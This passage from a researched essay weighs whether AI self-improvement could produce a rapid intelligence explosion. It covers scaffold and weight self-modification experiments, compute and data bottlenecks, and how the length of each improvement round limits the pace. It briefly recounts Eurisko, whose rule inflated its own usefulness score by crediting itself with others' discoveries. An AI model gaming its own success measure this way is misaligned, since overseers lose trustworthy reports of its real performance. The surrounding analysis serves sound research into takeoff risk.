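A model's weights are much harder to revise because no block of numbers is labelled "memory" or "arithmetic". Each ability depends on a great many weights, most weights contribute to many abilities, and researchers understand very few of them. A model with access to its own weights file could change any number in it, but usually neither the model nor anyone else could predict the effect. Training avoids this problem by calculating every adjustment from the model's errors, which takes data and computing power but no understanding of individual weights.

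AI might find a shortcut by learning to predict what an edit to the weights will do, as it has learned to predict how proteins fold. Sceptics answer that the information about which way to move each weight comes from running the model on examples, and that a predictor would still need a source for it.

The commenter who raised this problem in 2008 pictured the AI's mind as a "network of interconnected numerical values". Another reader replied that the AI doesn't need to modify itself, because building a better successor serves just as well. That is right, except that a successor has to be trained first, while a rewritten routine works as soon as the program restarts.

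### From proofs to tests

Early designs for self-improving programs avoided the problem of unreadable weights. Lenat's Eurisko, which Yudkowsky used as an example of self-improvement that stalls, stored its rules of thumb in a form that other rules could inspect and rewrite. Each rule had a score for its past usefulness. One rule raised its own score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. A program that can change how it measures success may raise its score without getting better at its task.

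Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, has a much stricter safeguard. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, the machine changes its code only if it finds a proof that the change will increase its expected utility. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that this is impractical because no one can prove whether a change such as a new testing tool will help a coding agent. The tool might help in one setting and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the agent's model was trained.

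Current systems therefore test each change and keep the versions that score well. This makes self-improvement possible in practice, but every round needs an experiment, and the result is limited by how well the test measures improvement.

### Prompts and scaffolds

The quickest thing for a model to change is its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), researchers told models to improve their own system prompts repeatedly and let them decide what counted as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in every run, typically within three rounds, saying that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". OpenAI's GPT-4o almost never stopped. In one run it kept adding material for 101 rounds, with no way to recognise that the additions had stopped helping.

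The Darwin Gödel Machine adds an outside test and lets an agent rewrite its whole scaffold. It began with a single coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Another model read the logs of that agent's failures and suggested a new feature, which the agent then wrote into its own code. The new version took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code, which only about half of the new versions could do.

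After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents came up with sensible engineering, such as replacing a few words in a file instead of the whole file, or attempting a problem several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

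Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
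| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23% | 14% |

When the first agent made all the changes, improvements never fed back into the process of improving, yet the SWE-bench score still reached 39 per cent. So 19 of the 30 points didn't require recursive self-improvement. The other 11 are some evidence that it helps, although the full system cost more than twice as much to run as this restricted version. The full system's better agents also used more computing than its first one, which may account for some of their advantage. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) deals with this problem by giving every version of an agent the same budget, so a higher score has to come from a better method.

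The scaffold seemed to be nearing the limit of what this model could do. OpenHands, a human-designed scaffold, solved 51 per cent of the same tasks with the same model. When the team put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffold, the score rose to 59.5 per cent without further self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the system, but leave open whether a longer run would have produced more gains.

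The improvements did not always carry over to other models. On Polyglot, a scaffold the system had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one percentage point. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several other studies in which a scaffold tuned on one set of tasks helped only partly on other tasks.

### A program that rewrites its own method of improvement

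The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its procedure for choosing what to improve next, because people had written it and fixed it in place. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does a task and another that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that improves its ability to improve, except that the model inside stays the same.

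The team ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and writing the reward rules used to train a simulated robot. The hyperagents built a tool for tracking their performance and a memory of what had worked. The team then moved them to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the part that proposes changes fixed. Within 50 rounds the hyperagents produced a grader that scored 0.63, where 1 would mean agreeing with the human experts every time. With the original, untrained version of that part, the score was still zero after 50 rounds.

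That result shows that the hyperagents had learned something general about improving programs. The zero exaggerates the difference, because the initial grader failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. But the improver had 50 rounds to fix that and usually didn't.

The gain then levelled off. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 after 200 rounds in which they could keep rewriting every part of themselves. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 in the same number of rounds, and the difference is not statistically significant. So learning how to improve gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but little or no lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues reasonably say that further gains are harder to find at higher scores, but a human-written grader scored 0.67 on the same test, so there was still room to improve. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating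 improvement.

### Does a fixed model set the limit?

Ord expects loops that change only the scaffold to level off quickly. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research. If the same model has to think of every redesign, it will probably find some improvements and then run out.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, agree that a fixed model has a ceiling but question what happens before it reaches that ceiling. They start from the fact that a score that begins at 0.4 and cannot exceed 1 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Gains must also shrink for an agent that can make only a fixed set of changes, but a new scaffold might enlarge that set. For example, an agent could write a script that tests one piece of code in isolation,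 then use it in later rounds to check fixes it could not check before.

If they are right, a scaffold could improve slowly for a while and then quickly, even though the model never changes. Safety rules that require new tests only after a company retrains a model would miss this. But being able to make more kinds of change does not guarantee continued progress, since each new kind may help less than the last.

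They have not tested this idea directly. When they gave a coding agent four rounds on each of 55 real software problems, the gains shrank towards zero. The amount of code changed also tapered off in 401 real development sessions, but the same happened with programmers before AI tools existed, so the cause is unclear. They propose an experiment that keeps the model fixed, adds new abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measures both the gain in each round and how many problems the agent can solve at all.

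Adding more copies does not remove the ceiling either. Choosing the best answer from several agents produces a result sooner, but not a better one than the best agent could eventually reach alone. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different problems. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried 30 agents built on models from one family, a majority failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and there was at least one problem that none of the 30 solved.

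The hyperagent results fit Ord's view better. Those programs gave themselves new tools, including a memory, but performed about as well as the others. But that was one set of tasks, and a stronger model might make better use of a new scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a strong model did better when it designed its own improvement process than when it followed a set procedure, while a medium-strength model did worse. Scaffold changes alone could cause foom only if a model already had enormous abilities that its current scaffold didn't use.

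### Fine-tuning a model's own weights

Fine-tuning is a short period of further training that changes a finished model's weights. A common low-cost method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. A model can direct either process by choosing what to train on, even if it doesn't understand its own weights.

In SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, the model writes a "self-edit" of training material and settings, which a fixed fine-tuning step then applies, according to *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026). In the original 2025 experiment, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a model with seven billion weights a passage to read. The model wrote notes on the passage, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage again.

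After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly, and adding its own notes to the training raised this to 39.7 per cent. The researchers then rewarded the model for writing notes that led to better answers, and after two rounds it scored 47 per cent. The model had therefore become better at changing its own weights, which is a form of recursive self-improvement. But testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and when the model learned one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones. The skill it improved, absorbing facts from a passage, is also much narrower than AI research.

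The models in *Recursive Self-Editing* go further by writing code that edits their own weights. Repeated self-training can make a model drift, so the system accepts an edit only if the changed model passes a fixed test whose problems the editor never sees. Eurisko lacked this kind of protection. The test also lets the model edit its weights without being able to predict the effect, as long as it can test many edits.

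*SIA* (2026) changes both the scaffold and the weights. A separate agent decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train a LoRA for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The paper compares SIA with five other self-improving or automated systems and lists none of them as changing the weights.

A model that judges its own improvements may have the same blind spots when judging as when doing the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this problem, in which several copies of a model work together and the model is then trained on the group's results. The method produces useful training material, but the paper leaves faster gains in each cycle to future work.

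### Writing the next model's training

An AI can also improve the code and data used to train another model. This is the route described in the 2008 reply, and it has produced much larger changes than self-editing. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max had trained Google's small Gemma-3-4B model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The agents could do focused jobs like this but could not yet match human teams at making a model good at many things.

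Seven months later, agents did that too for one small model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion weights, and told them to raise its average score on six kinds of task. Each agent had eight chips. The agents chose the data, wrote the training programs and decided which experiments to run, without research advice from people or help from any outside model. They could see one set of tests but did not know about a second.

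After 104 hours, the score on the visible tests had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, and on the hidden tests from 9.2 to 48.2. The official version, which the model's developer had trained to follow instructions, scored 66.5 and 47.9. The agents' model was better at multi-step tasks and coding but clearly worse at logic and mathematics. The developer's separate reasoning model scored much higher than both, at 80.5 and 63.0.

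The experiment cost about $11,800, about $1,100 for the agents' thinking and the rest for chips. Progress slowed sharply as the score rose. The agents reached about 50 points after spending $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, but the last six points cost roughly $8,000. Zhou and colleagues think a lack of variety was the clearest limit. All four agents were copies of the same model, and within an hour they had built on the same public dataset. They tried few alternatives and rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct.

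The agents greatly changed the new model's weights but not their own. Claude Opus 5.5 was no better at research when the experiment ended, and the new model was far too weak to replace it. The agents also combined known methods and used public data that stronger models had partly written. To build a better Opus, they would have to improve on the best existing methods without a stronger model to learn from. Athanor is therefore good evidence that AI can do much of the work of making a successor, but not that the successor will be better than the model that made it.

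Google DeepMind came closer to a full loop in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to generate changes to a program and an automatic test to select which to keep. AlphaEvolve made part of the code used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 70 gains of that size. The change also made the next model faster to train rather than more intelligent. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve did not change its own search method.

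A new training method is harder to check than faster code, because checking it usually requires training a model. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid most of these training runs by predicting how much each proposal will help and checking the predictor against a small number of real runs. If such predictions became reliable for frontier models, AI could search through far more ideas before training a model to test one.

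### Designing better chips

AI can also improve the chips that its successors will run on. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips and rewrote the design without them. Google checked the new circuit and included it in a forthcoming chip. The change did not alter Gemini's weights or abilities. A new generation of chips takes years to produce, so this route is far too slow to cause a rise to superintelligence within weeks.

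## How much progress depends on computing power and data

An AI that became superintelligent within weeks would have to do so on chips that already exist. Yudkowsky thought this possible because he expected better ideas to matter more than bigger computers. So far ideas and computers have improved together, and researchers disagree about how much AI would have improved without the growth in computing power.

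### What companies spend on compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or more than a thousandfold every five years. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that the installed computing power from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, grows about 2.3-fold a year. The largest training runs have therefore taken a growing share of the chips. They have also become longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in their compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

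The final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, a small part of what the company spent on research compute in 2024. Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of this to compute for research and development and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the $6.8 billion spent on compute in 2025 would become about $27 billion in 2026.

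Most research compute goes to finding out what works. At OpenAI, final training runs took about a tenth of research compute in 2024. Epoch AI found that final runs also took less than half at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that producing data takes about 20 per cent of companies' compute.

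Companies probably wouldn't spend this much on experiments if their researchers could work out the answers by thinking. But today's researchers are human, and an AI that was much better at research might need fewer experiments.

If the stock of chips stayed fixed during an intelligence explosion, the AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat inference, experiment and training compute as three separate possible bottlenecks. AI labour is already growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

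### Dividing the credit between chips and methods

Researchers usually measure a new method by the compute it saves, so one that needs a third as much counts as a threefold efficiency gain. A company's "effective compute" is the compute it uses multiplied by that gain. If a company has four times as much compute as before and its methods are three times as efficient, it has twelve times the effective compute, as if it had kept its old methods and bought twelve times as many chips.

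Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over about ten years, the computing power used to build them grew roughly ten-million-fold.

A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter explains why such estimates are fragile. One method picks a level of ability and tracks how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Another fits an equation that relates ability to compute and release date. Because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, both methods depend on a small number of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Annualizing that one comparison would imply that AI becomes more than 200 million times as efficient every year.

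The main estimates for language models range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with margins of error from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some of the equations falsely assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower one prominent estimate of the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The review's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

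Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. They don't confirm one another, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

At a gain of tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. So large a gain is hard to explain, because the two models' designs are fairly similar. The Epoch review suggests that much of it may have come from better training data, and that some methods may save more compute the more of it a company uses.

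### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation by training small models. They undid a modern Transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

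They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, while most later changes to it seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold.

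| Source of the gain | Estimated effect at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes studied | 2.6-fold |

The first two rows are both scale-dependent and together make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. Someone who trained only very small models, using about 10¹⁶ operations, would have gained perhaps 20-fold from the same years of progress. Ordinary chip improvements would have given a gain of about 32-fold over ten years.

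A fast measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from training larger models rather than from finding better designs. Suppose a company adopts one good design and spends the next five years only training larger models with it. Its methods would seem to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with the LSTM, because their advantage over it grows with scale, but they would show no improvement compared with an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress would stop in an intelligence explosion that ran on a fixed stock of chips.

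However, the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the study had to extend its trends across four or more orders of magnitude of compute to reach the frontier of 2023. An earlier version of the paper extended them further and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since then. The Epoch review adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

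Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only with larger models. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became extremely valuable with larger models. A million AI researchers who could run only small experiments might reject the next such idea.

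### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra researchers are useless without more compute, just as extra drivers are useless without more cars. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Between zero and 1, extra researchers help less and less, and the pace of research approaches a ceiling.

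Davidson works through this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula that gives compute and labour equal weight:

pace = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today, so the pace also starts at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2.

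| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Small differences in elasticity have little effect on the speed of research when the workforce is ten times today's, but they largely determine it when the workforce is thousands of times larger. To fit ten years of progress into three weeks, research would have to run about 170 times as fast as now. Even with unlimited labour, that requires an elasticity of at least about 0.88. Davidson reports estimates for other parts of the economy ranging from about 0.45 to 0.87, with US manufacturing at 0.7. If the elasticity for AI research were in that range, better software alone could not produce foom.

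A shortage of compute can stop an explosion even without a ceiling. The usual test, as in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, leaves out experiments. Ho and Whitfill's correction for Epoch includes them, with an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of exactly 1. They estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending and assume that it contributes the same share of the results. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed raises total effort by only 26 per cent, and every estimate of r, the returns to research effort, falls by two thirds. Their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

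The answer depends heavily on that two-thirds share. Researchers have guessed that they would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies that compute's share is only roughly 40 per cent. With that share, 1.89 falls to 1.13 and an explosion is possible again.

The speed of software progress matters just as much. Eth and Davidson point out that these estimates of r assume efficiency grows threefold a year, which is probably too slow. If it grows tenfold and research effort grew as fast as Ho and Whitfill thought, r roughly doubles. For language models, r could then be nearly 4 before any other correction, 1.3 after allowing for experiments, and 0.66 if half the measured progress also depended on larger training runs. All these adjustments are defensible, so it is hard to place much weight on any single value of r.

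### What the companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies can easily use compute in place of people, they should buy much more of it per researcher as it gets cheaper, and they did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can readily replace each other and there is no ceiling.

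The second version of their model counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute. The cost of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay because the largest runs grew so quickly, but companies kept buying them. In this version, the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of drivers and cars. A software explosion would then be possible only if new ideas became easier to find as AI improved, and in that case even a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off.

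Better algorithms don't get around the limit in this version. They reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the final run to the same degree, so the company wants to test its ideas on correspondingly more powerful models. Learning more from small tests would help. If researchers can predict the result of a full run from tests a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better at this than people are, but an AI that kept getting better at it could escape the limit.

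The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is the quantity the second version is about. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The first version is also shaky, since pricing compute differently lowers its elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below 1, although at that value the equal-weights formula would still allow research to speed up about 300-fold.

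The history of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model will improve as it grows, gives some idea of how far small tests can be trusted. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data. In 2022 a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that the rule called for too little data, an error later researchers traced partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the rule made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient. A misleading set of small experiments could therefore waste roughly three quarters of a large run's compute, a large loss but far from enough to stop progress. Chan and colleagues cite both scaling laws as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate usefully from small runs.

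### Davidson's reply

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also mostly cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has no use for them at first, but over the years its owners find ways to use them. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

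The economic estimates also cover the effect of having more workers, but not better ones. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. The median guess was six times faster. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and find improvements that need little testing. Davidson therefore considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, and thinks the true elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

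One reader of the article raised a further problem with the simple formula. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the research workforce by three or four. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes for each other, extra chips would be nearly worthless by now because there would be too few people to use them, yet companies still want both. Davidson found this argument convincing against the version of the formula that uses raw compute, but less convincing against the version that counts large experiments, because the number of those has changed much less.

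Davidson replies to that version that large experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, as training runs outgrew the supply of chips, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This argument is weaker than it looks because, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer at ever larger scale, which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

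Davidson expects limits on compute to slow an intelligence explosion only slightly at first, but possibly a lot once AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year on existing chips. The Epoch review forecasts strong bottlenecks, but still estimates about a 15 per cent chance of software progress of that size in a year once AI has automated the research, which is within Davidson's range.

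### Does a smarter model need far more data?

Data could run short even if compute did not. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and data should grow by the same factor, so a training run with 10,000 times the compute needs about 100 times as much text. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress.

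Some sceptics argue that this rules out foom. A language model learns by imitating text, they say, and people wrote nearly all of it. A small set of examples can bring out an ability the model already has, or add a narrow one, but making it much smarter in general takes a dataset about as large as the one it was first trained on. To imitate a mind far beyond ours, it would need an enormous amount of text written at that level, which doesn't exist. The model would have to write that text itself, improving on its own ability in small steps, and each step would use a great deal of compute.

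This argument depends on models continuing to learn as inefficiently as they do today. Language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever processes, so there is plenty of room to learn more from the same text. Predicting text can also require more than imitating its author. To predict the results section of a physics paper, for example, a model has to know some physics, and the physicist who wrote the paper may not have known the results beforehand.

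Models can also make their own training data in fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. AlphaZero used a similar method to master chess in four hours. Chan and colleagues think AI research is fairly well suited to this, because agents can change a training program and quickly measure whether it works better. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive.

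Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues. The paper adds that new model designs and training algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025. One way to improve data is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. But the teacher must already be better than the model it trains, so distillation alone can't improve the best model.

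If progress comes mostly from data, it may depend less on ever larger training runs. The Epoch review suggests that AI might then cause an intelligence explosion just by building better practice tasks. But much of the best data still comes from people. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that companies that rush the work will "just produce slop" and that the shortage of human experts is a serious limit.

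### Would a shortage of data stop an explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that the shortage is real and identifies two ways it would slow AI down. One is that the quality of human data is limited. Companies can now improve a dataset by removing bad material or hiring better experts, but an AI that has surpassed those experts must produce examples better than any it has seen. It could do this by thinking for a long time about each one, which would take a lot of compute.

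The article calls the other a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer because they learned from millions of human-written explanations, discussions and programs. If an AI invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for the new design. The AI might then be worse than human researchers at working with its own design, even if it matched them on the old methods. It could write new textbooks and exercises for its successors, but models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

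Forethought argues that these delays would lengthen every step, but each step would still be shorter than the one before. Suppose an AI would otherwise take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. If scarce data makes both steps 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. Forethought expects the explosion to take at most about twice as long as it otherwise would.

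The reasoning is sound if the handicap stays the same, but there is little evidence that it would. Each new design could be less like anything people have recorded than the last, and good examples could get harder to make as the AI improved. The handicap would then grow with every step and might cancel the acceleration. One reader suggested that an explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do, because judging which ideas are promising in a fast-moving field requires learning from few examples. Forethought also grants that a lack of data could significantly delay when AI first automates AI research.

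Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, expects a much longer delay. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running, coordinating dozens of projects and operating enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so a more efficient learner would still lack the data to learn it. Reed thinks that gathering enough recordings would take months, and that the first attempt to train on them would fail, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years. He also thinks an automated researcher would be worst at inventing new kinds of AI.

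The TSMC example is the least relevant to foom, because an explosion in software doesn't need better chip factories. Reed's point about research judgement is stronger, since AI would need that judgement from the beginning. Still, AI companies can record their own researchers' work as it happens, and they have more data about AI research than about any other profession.

Reed's argument applies more strongly to what comes after the explosion. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job wearing cameras for four months, which would give an AI more than 300 years of recorded experience per job. Foom as Yudkowsky defined it would be over long before the recordings were finished. An AI that reached superintelligence in three weeks would have to learn about the physical world from what people had already written down, simulations, and whatever experiments it could complete in that time.

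## How quickly one generation of AI can build the next

Chips and data limit how much an AI company can gain from each round of improvement, but reaching superintelligence within weeks also requires short rounds. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it is three months, a company completes four rounds a year, however large each improvement is.

Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out generation time. In the equation behind *r*, the returns to research effort, ability rises continuously, so every small gain immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the earlier worked example, efficiency becomes infinite after about fourteen and a half months at *r* = 1.5. But a better training method doesn't speed up research until a training run has used it to produce a new model. If each run takes three months, the company can finish only four new models, one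 after another, in those fourteen and a half months.

Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough, but it is less accurate for a process whose steps last months.

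Doubling time, which researchers measure more often, can also hide how long each generation takes. Suppose four successive rounds of three months multiply an AI's ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to eleven days, even though every round still takes three months. Over the year, ability rises about 33,000-fold. So ability can grow enormously while generation time stays fixed, but the growth comes in a few large steps.

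### When growth can become infinite

Ord proves exactly when a loop made of separate rounds can reach infinite ability by a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. A singularity occurs if and only if both of these are true:

Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

For ability to pass every level in a finite time, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any limit. If the total time were infinite, only a finite number of rounds could finish before any given date, and their finite gains would have a finite sum. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish within the total time, and their combined gains carry ability past every level.

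Large gains in each round can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even gains of 1, then a half, then a third and so on can produce one, because their sum has no limit. Ord concludes that a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds. In the usual continuous equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. When each round takes time, Ord expects that growth will by default be faster than exponential but never become infinite.

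The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite. But the eighth doubling would have to take less than six days, including the design and manufacture of the new chips. No chip factory can work that fast, and the improvements have also needed more and more researchers and money.

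The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15 months. But if no generation can take less than one month, the sixth reaches that floor and only nine finish within 15 months. The tenth finishes a few days later.

Growth can still be very fast. If each generation doubles the AI's ability, ten generations make it about a thousand times as capable, and from then on it improves about 4,000-fold a year. But in any three-week period it would complete at most one generation, and so one doubling. The continuous models most resemble foom near the end, when doublings take days and then hours, and the floor rules out doublings that fast.

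Foom doesn't require a singularity, though. Suppose the rounds took a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on. The total time would grow without limit, so ability could not become infinite by any finite date, but about 91,000 rounds would fit into the first year. Foom depends mainly on how short a round can get in practice, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### From human speed to machine speed

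Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, and describes how an explosion might unfold if they can't. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth settles at a much higher percentage rate. Finally, AI approaches some limit on its ability and progress levels off.

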